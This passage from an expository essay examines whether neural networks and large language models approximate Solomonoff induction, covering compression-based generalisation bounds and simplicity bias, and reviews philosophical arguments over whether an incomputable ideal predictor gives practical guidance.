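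In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove that these models approximate Solomonoff induction. Their argument starts from arithmetic coding, which uses any predictor's forecasts to compress a text to a length of about the predictor's total log loss. The compressed text, the language model and a decoder together form a program that prints the text $x$, so this program is one of those in Solomonoff's sum $M(x)$. They build the model's parameters into the reference machine, so the parameters don't count towards the program's length. They then add up the contributions of such programs, one for each random seed, and call the total $\overline M(x)$.

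Their first theorem states that $\overline M(x)$ never exceeds $M(x)$ and approaches it as the model's loss falls. The inequality is correct, because $\overline M$ includes only some of the programs in $M$. A lower loss shortens the compressed text, which raises $\overline M(x)$. But a lower bound can rise without getting close to the quantity it bounds, and the proof gives no limit on the remaining gap.

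According to the second theorem, the model's forecasts approximate Solomonoff's. Wan and Mei calculate that forecasts based on $\overline M$ are proportional to the model's own, as expected, since they built $\overline M$ from the model's forecasts. They then go from $\overline M$ to $M$ with an approximation sign and give no error bound.

The same argument would also imply that Laplace's rule approximates Solomonoff induction, because that rule yields an arithmetic code too. But on the sequence 010101..., the rule's forecasts settle near one half, while Solomonoff's approach certainty. The inequality $\overline M\le M$ shows only that Solomonoff's predictor does about as well as the language model, which dominance already guarantees for every computable predictor. Showing that the language model approximates Solomonoff induction requires an inequality in the other direction.

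Building the parameters into the reference machine also hides most of the complexity. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits. A program that simulates this reference machine on an ordinary one might need nearly that many bits, unless someone finds a shorter description of the model. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and resource limits. A useful claim therefore has to fix the machine in advance and state how close the approximation is.

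*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises a different objection, that the training data, not log loss, determines how much weight each source receives. If a developer doubles the share of computer code, the ideal predictor for the new data gives code more weight, and log loss can be minimised on either mixture. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, the program generator supplied weights based on program length. With human text, the weights depend on what people wrote and what developers kept. More computation brings the network closer to the mixture in its training data, but does not turn that mixture into Solomonoff's.

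This objection is sound, but a weaker claim still holds. If a source supplies a share $w$ of the training data, the exact mixture's regret against it is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, however that share was determined. The bound is about 30 bits for a source that supplied a billionth of the data. A language model close enough to the mixture could therefore learn many kinds of pattern quickly without being universal.

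Genewein and colleagues cite tests of whether real language models have a property that every Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the observations does not matter. Suppose such a predictor gives heads a probability of 60 per cent on the next toss. Its forecasts of heads for the toss after that, one made after seeing heads and one after seeing tails, must also average 60 per cent when weighted 60 to 40. Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violated this rule. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. That is true, but without a bound on how far a real network can be from a perfectly trained one, any violation can be attributed to imperfect training, so these tests could not refute the theory.

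Their review also splits a network's expected loss on a source $\mu$ into three parts: the unavoidable loss, the regret of Solomonoff's predictor, and the gap between that predictor and the network. For a network $\pi$, the correct form of the last part is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\log_2\frac{M(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

The review instead averages over sequences drawn from $M$. The two averages can differ enormously, as the rare-prefix construction shows.

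### Random networks favour simple functions

The arguments so far explain a network's forecasts by its training data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a preference that is present before training. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which take a list of 0s and 1s and return a single 0 or 1. A function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 outputs specifies it, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions.

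Mingard and colleagues drew a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. If all functions were equally likely, almost every draw would give a string with no pattern. Instead, the probability of a function $f$ roughly followed

$$P(f)\approx2^{-\tilde K(f)},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ measures how well a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression can shorten the string. The choice of distribution for the random parameters made little difference.

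This preference is strong enough to offset the far greater number of complicated functions. There are about $2^k$ functions with descriptions of $k$ bits, so if each has a probability of about $2^{-k}$, every level of complexity gets a similar total probability. If all functions were equally probable, half of those that fit the training examples would output 1 on any new input and half would output 0, so the learner could infer nothing about new inputs from the examples.

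Mingard and colleagues then treated $P(f)$ as a Bayesian prior and combined it with the functions' errors on the training data. The resulting posterior accurately predicted which functions networks learned in ordinary training. They also varied the strength of the networks' bias towards simple functions by moving them between an ordered and a chaotic regime. They conclude that networks generalise well because this bias matches structure in the data.

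The networks' preference resembles Solomonoff's prior in that both give a hypothesis less weight the longer its description is. Mingard and colleagues call the similarity qualitative and suggest exploring the link to the optimality of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg doubts that this will help. The experiment identifies a preference for functions whose descriptions a particular type of compression can shorten. Lempel–Ziv compression does not shorten the binary digits of π, for example, although a short program can print them. Every computable predictor favours sequences that are short under some code, so a match with one code does not make the preference universal. Sterkenburg argues that the next step is to ask which kinds of data suit this preference.

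Mingard and colleagues could reply that their result does not depend on Lempel–Ziv compression, since they report similar results with other measures of complexity. This makes the finding less likely to be an accident of one measure, but it does not establish that the preference is universal, because all these measures are computable and each must miss some patterns that a program could generate. Their explanation of generalisation, however, requires only a preference that suits the data, and Sterkenburg accepts that such a finding is interesting and may be important. The experiment still does not extend the guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor to neural networks.

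### Guarantees from compressed size

A trained network can have a guarantee of its own if it has a short description. Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong answers. Suppose that $m$ independent examples come from a fixed source and that a model $h$ has a description of $L$ bits in a code chosen before anyone sees the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the code then satisfies

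$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss on the training examples and $R(h)$ is the expected loss on new ones.

The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance, for which Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ to $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. It then covers every model at once by giving each model of $L$ bits a share $\delta\,2^{-L}$ of the permitted chance of failure. These shares add up to at most $\delta$ if no model's description is the beginning of another's. Setting $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a model's share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula. The factor $2^{-L}$ has the same role as the prior weight in a mixture.

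For a model of a million bits, 100 million examples and $\delta=0.01$, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{693{,}147+4.6}{200{,}000{,}000}}\approx0.059.$$

If the model is wrong on 10 per cent of the training examples, it is therefore wrong on at most about 16 per cent of new ones. Almost all of that 6-point margin comes from the model's length. For a model with a billion parameters at 16 bits each, the same number of examples gives a limit above 7, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

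Compression can determine whether the guarantee is useful. Suppose a billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion examples. The formula allows a gap of up to 0.53 at 16 bits per parameter, but only 0.13 at one bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues' requential coding gives useful guarantees for large language models because it reaches about one bit per parameter.

The words in a document depend on each other, so they are not independent examples. If 100 million words come from 100,000 independent documents, and each document counts as one example, the million-bit model's limit rises from 0.059 to 1.86, which is useless. The 2024 paper *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* avoids this problem with an inequality that allows for dependence between successive tokens, the words or parts of words that a model predicts.

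Log loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. One remedy is to mix a small share of a uniform distribution into the model's forecasts. With 50,000 possible tokens and a share of 10 per cent, the loss on any token is at most about 19 bits. The gap in the formula must then be multiplied by almost 19, so 0.059 becomes about 1.1 bits per token.

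Wan and Mei's reference machine is again a problem here, because the code has to be fixed before the data are seen. If one could build the trained parameters into the machine afterwards, every model would have a description of almost zero bits, including one that had memorised the training set. The bound would then falsely imply that all of them perform well.

These bounds hold for every source, but they are useful only if a model with a short description also fits the training data well. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, connect this to Solomonoff induction and MDL, which predict that simpler models generalise better when the data come from a simple source. They look for such models by removing parts of a network. The bounds cannot explain why ordinary training finds such compressible networks.

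### Trained networks as compressors

Any predictor can serve as a compressor, so researchers can also test how general a network is by having it compress unfamiliar data. Genewein and colleagues report an experiment by Delétang and colleagues, who used language models trained only on text to compress images and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column shows how much the model's own size would add for one gigabyte of data.

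| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general file compressor | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 0 |
| PNG, an image format | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 0 |
| FLAC, an audio format | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 0 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 0.7 |
| Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,000 |

Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although it was trained only on text. This is good evidence that it had learned some patterns not specific to language. The small transformer compressed text well but more than doubled the size of images and speech. The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because all the methods had to compress data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, the most the models could process at once, while ordinary compressors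 can normally exploit repetitions over longer stretches.

If the receiver does not already have Chinchilla, its 140 gigabytes of parameters count as part of the compressed file. Chinchilla would then have to compress about 1.1 terabytes of images before it saved any space compared with FLAC, the best standard method on images in this test. The parameters add a fixed amount to the file size, like the constant in a regret bound, and this amount matters just as much on small data sets.

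Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough that their compression gains would outweigh the size of their parameters. They trained transformers with up to 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or combinations of these, then used them to compress a gigabyte of each type from other collections. Even when the parameters were counted in the compressed size, the best small transformers beat general compressors and specialised formats. On audio, they reduced the data to 49 per cent of its original size, compared with 54 per cent for FLAC.

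The small models did well only on types of data seen in training. A model trained on text and images could compress images from a new collection, but not audio. The small models are therefore poor candidates for universal predictors, though they are good evidence that a short program can predict familiar types of data well. Transfer to unfamiliar types appears somewhere between 20 million and several billion parameters, but the experiments with small and large models also used different training data. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether large models transfer because their training text already contains similar patterns or because their design favours patterns that occur in many kinds of data.

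## Does an ideal that cannot be computed give practical guidance?

Supporters of Solomonoff's predictor regard it as a standard for practical methods to approach, even though no program can reach it. Critics reply that almost any method counts as approaching it, and that getting closer to it can make forecasts worse. The ideal is more useful for showing that a method falls short and for proving that some goals are impossible.

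### The gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability, the prior behind the predictor, could serve as a "gold standard" for methods of induction despite being incomputable. In 2009, Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability*, added that its incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Rathmanner and Hutter defend the gold standard with an argument that has three premises:

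- Solomonoff's predictor is the optimal general method of prediction.
- In other fields, people have made good use of an optimum that they could not calculate.
- Programs can approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

They conclude that the predictor can guide the design of practical methods.

Rathmanner and Hutter's main example is chess. A program that searched every continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. Deep Blue searched only part of the tree, estimated the value of the positions it reached, and beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They also cite quantum electrodynamics, which could in theory predict almost any chemical process. The calculations are usually infeasible, so chemists use approximations.

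A chess program that searches deeper and deeper eventually plays perfectly, because the tree of possible games is finite, but a computable predictor never matches Solomonoff's, however much time it has. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this difference matters little in practice, since people can use only feasible approximations in either case. But they concede that useful approximations may be more likely when a problem is infeasible rather than incomputable, and they describe the existing approximations of Solomonoff's predictor as infeasible, crude or limited.

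They have a better example in a measure of similarity. Let $K(x|y)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$. Two objects are similar if each is easy to produce from the other, so one can define their distance as

$$\frac{\max\{K(x|y),K(y|x)\}}{\max\{K(x),K(y)\}}.$$

The normalized information distance, which is defined using Kolmogorov complexity $K$, is close to 0 for near-identical objects and close to 1 for unrelated ones. It cannot be computed, but researchers replaced $K$ with the output length of an ordinary file compressor. They used the result to build an accurate evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA, and a tree of more than 50 languages. The incomputable definition led directly to a working tool, but no theorem about $K$ guaranteed that the tool would succeed. Its success depended on whether the compressor could find the relevant patterns.

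The MDL principle draws less on the ideal. Its founder, Jorma Rissanen, named algorithmic complexity as the main inspiration but called its role "inspirational, only" (quoted in Sterkenburg 2016, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*). He thought almost everything about the theory had to change before anyone could use it.

### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

A related argument comes from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to reason and pursue goals well. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein made it in a 2014 research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, calls the method unbounded analysis. The argument runs as follows:

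- If nobody can say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, then people do not yet understand the problem.
- Faster computers and cleverer shortcuts will not supply the missing understanding.
- A solution that needs unlimited computing power shows what a practical program should approximate.

Researchers should therefore look for the unlimited solution first.

In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not determine the next one. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching all continuations. Shannon estimated that it would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move, but the description was enough to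 refute Poe.

A reader commenting on the dialogue called the comparison "a bit fishy". Shannon's perfect player needs an enormous amount of computing power, but Solomonoff's predictor needs an infinite amount. Shannon also explained how to look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions by simple features, such as the pieces left on the board. Later chess programs worked in much the same way. Nobody has found an equally direct way to turn Solomonoff's predictor into a practical one that is nearly as general.

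Unbounded analysis works best when the flaw is in the specification of the problem. For example, the dogmatic prior is a universal prior that can make an agent refuse forever to try anything new, even with unlimited computing power.

The method can mislead when limited computing power is itself the problem. With unlimited time, a forecaster could find the seed of a secure pseudorandom generator and predict its output with near certainty, but a fast forecaster should give every bit a probability of one half. If the fast forecaster copies the ideal's confidence and gives a guessed bit a probability of 0.9, its average loss rises from 1 bit per step to 1.74 bits. Logical induction, which came from the same research programme as the agenda, avoids this mistake by making limited computing power part of the problem.

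### Does every method approximate the ideal?

Sterkenburg distinguishes two claims about the gold standard. The first is that machine learning is moving towards Solomonoff's predictor as computers improve. The second is that researchers should try to move towards it.

Sterkenburg objects that the description excludes nothing, since any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits. For example, suppose the earlier machine, which behaves like a fair coin unless its input starts with 200 zeros, used Laplace's rule of succession instead of the fair coin. It would still define a Solomonoff predictor, but an approximation that leaves out the inputs starting with 200 zeros would be exactly Laplace's rule. Including more inputs would bring it closer to the ideal, as the usual definition of an approximation requires. Yet Laplace's rule never learns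 to predict the sequence 010101...

A defender can answer this objection by choosing the machine in advance and stating the gap, but then needs a reason for choosing that machine.

The advice runs into the same difficulty, because there are infinitely many Solomonoff predictors and the optimality theorems apply to all of them. Solomonoff long considered this a serious flaw and searched for an objective machine, but he eventually accepted the choice of machine as a way to express what the forecaster already knows. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting existing knowledge, even all of science, at the start of the data instead. The sequence is then already long, so the choice of machine should have little effect on the forecasts. This is a reasonable answer if short programs can translate between the candidate machines. It does not help if a machine's bias is strong enough to persist even after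 that knowledge is included, and it assumes exact forecasts.

Sterkenburg also objects to the advice because no computable stage has universal reliability, the property that made the ideal worth copying. The theorems also don't help us decide which of two approximations will do better over the next thousand observations. Two approximations may never agree, which is part of Neth's dilemma. Sterkenburg thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and the mathematics is hardly needed to support that.

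That last criticism is a little too harsh, because dominance limits how much a forecaster can lose by following the advice. Suppose a forecaster keeps half the weight on an existing predictor and gives the other half to a new family of hypotheses. The mixture's total loss can exceed the old predictor's by at most 1 bit, on any sequence of any length. If one of the new hypotheses is right, the mixture's loss may be thousands of bits lower. The forecaster therefore has a strong reason to add hypotheses whenever computing time allows. But the regret bound does not include computing time, which is usually what limits the list, so it doesn't help a forecaster choose between two families when there is time to run only one.

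Sterkenburg recommends that researchers instead study the bias that each learning method must have, and ask which kinds of data suit it.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

If the theorems proved that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, they would give practical guidance even to people who never approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg finds this argument in many writings on the subject, including the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, and states it in this form:

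- Solomonoff's predictors prefer simple continuations, meaning those that keep the whole sequence compressible.
- Solomonoff's predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
- Therefore, predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

Sterkenburg's reply uses the theorem that these predictors are also mixtures over all lower semicomputable sources, with weights of the same kind. A Bayesian mixture assumes that the source is one of its hypotheses. The phrase "in essentially every case" hides the same assumption, because the proof of reliability covers only sources on that list. With both steps spelled out, the argument becomes:

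- Solomonoff's predictors assume that the source is lower semicomputable.
- They are reliable if the source is lower semicomputable.

The argument no longer involves simplicity and applies to any Bayesian mixture over a countable list of hypotheses. Sterkenburg's thesis adds that some universal semimeasures outside Solomonoff's family are just as reliable, so reliable prediction does not require this preference for compressible sequences.

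The thesis also considers a possible defence. The premises of every valid proof already contain its conclusion, so circularity in this sense is not a fault. A proof can still be useful if it turns one assumption into another that people find easier to accept. The defender would then have to show that compressibility is a natural measure of simplicity, and there is a good argument for this. A description is useful only if someone can decode it. By the Church–Turing thesis, any decoding rule can be carried out by some Turing machine, and a universal machine can simulate every Turing machine. Program length therefore takes account of every possible way of describing things.

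The constant is again the weak point. One can build a machine that prints a particular record of a million coin tosses if the first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program. On this machine the record has a complexity of about 1 bit, and the complexity of any other object rises by at most 1 bit. The machine differs only slightly from the ordinary one, but few people would call the record simple. Sterkenburg concludes that the measure describes how well a sequence fits a chosen set of decoding rules, not simplicity in any absolute sense.

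Rathmanner and Hutter also offer empirical evidence for Occam's razor. Compression methods that exploit repeating structure work well on pictures of natural scenery, and numbers with short descriptions appear more often on the internet, according to a count using Google. These findings are a sensible reason to favour simple hypotheses, but they support Occam's razor as an assumption about the world, which someone could make without Solomonoff's theorems.

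In 2016 Sterkenburg saw more promise in defending the theory by universal optimality, the aim of doing about as well as any computable rival. Sterkenburg later gave up this defence too, because of the diagonal argument.

### Is closer always better?

Philosophers also debate this question more generally. Ideal epistemology studies standards of rationality that no reasoner with limited abilities could meet. Jennifer Carr defends it in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2021). Sterkenburg compares the gold standard to Carr's project, in which reasoners can still try to approximate a standard they cannot reach.

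One such standard is coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability. As Neth notes, there are proofs that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel asks why people who cannot be fully coherent should try to get closer. Staffel answers, based partly on work with Glauber De Bona, that getting closer brings some of the benefits of coherence if they do it in the right way.

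Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, so the two sum to 1.2 instead of 1. We can measure the error by adding the squared differences between each probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0.

| Rain | No rain | Sum | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.610 | 0.410 |
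| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Lowering only the probability of rain removes half of the excess but makes the forecast worse if it rains. If the true chance of rain is 80 per cent, the average error rises from 0.52 to 0.57. Lowering both probabilities equally removes the same amount of excess and reduces the error whether or not it rains. So does every step along the straight line from the first row to the last, because the squared error at a point partway along a line is never larger than the corresponding weighted average of the errors at the line's ends.

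The right step can also depend on how forecasts are scored. Solomonoff's prior is itself incoherent because it is a semimeasure. Suppose its forecasts are 0.6 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0. Rescaling them to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the log loss whichever bit comes next, but if that bit is a 0, the squared error rises from 1.00 to 1.125. Adding 0.1 to each forecast instead would reduce both losses in either case.

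To follow the straight line, the forecaster has to know where it ends. This is easy when the forecasts are two known probabilities, but impossible for Solomonoff's forecasts, which cannot be computed. In the earlier example of the program search, an extra year of searching cut the estimated probability of a 1 from one half to 0.001. The search improved the approximation to the prior by adding a program that belongs in the sum. But if the next bit is a 1, it raised the log loss from 1 bit to about 10, and the forecaster had no way to know this at the time.

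If closeness to the ideal means a smaller approximation gap, Li and Teng's average-case bound guarantees that getting closer reduces excess error on average over sources drawn from the prior, though not for each source. The advice to get closer is therefore sound only when a theorem like this supports the measure of closeness, and nobody can calculate the approximation gap for a universal mixture.

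### Target, yardstick or source of impossibility results

These objections apply mainly to using the ideal as a target. Researchers can also use it to judge methods built on other principles, or to prove that no program can do certain things.

| Use | Effect of the choice of machine | Effect of incomputability | Risk from partial steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to approximate | decides what to approximate | every version that runs loses the full guarantee | yes |
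| Yardstick | shifts the comparison by up to the translator's length | can reveal a shortfall but cannot certify closeness | none |
| Source of impossibility results | none | none, since the proofs concern what programs cannot do | none |

An ideal predictor that cannot be computed is still useful for judging practical ones, because its loss can be bounded. Laplace's rule loses 103 bits on the first hundred symbols of 010101... If a 20-bit program prints the sequence, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 20 bits, so Laplace's rule is at least 83 bits worse. On a machine that needs a 200-bit translator to run that program, the bound rises to 220 bits, which is too loose to show a shortfall after a hundred symbols. After a thousand symbols, Laplace's rule has lost more than 1,000 bits, well above the bound on either machine. This comparison can show that a predictor falls short of the ideal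 but not that it comes close, because no general procedure can rule out a short program that explains the data better.

The impossibility results avoid all three problems. Putnam's construction defeats every computable predictor, whatever the reference machine. A designer can conclude that no program will learn every computable source, and should ask which sources any supposedly universal method misses. Legg's incompleteness limit is similarly a reason not to look for a proof that a particular program learns every sequence up to a high complexity. The main objection to using these results as guidance is that the sequences behind them may be too slow to compute for anyone to encounter them.

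Sterkenburg's advice to study the bias of each method rests on the result that no computable predictor is universal, which is the only reason a bias is unavoidable. How easily a designer can follow this advice depends on the method. A designer can state exactly which sources context tree weighting covers and name simple sequences that it never learns, but nobody can yet do the same for a large language model.
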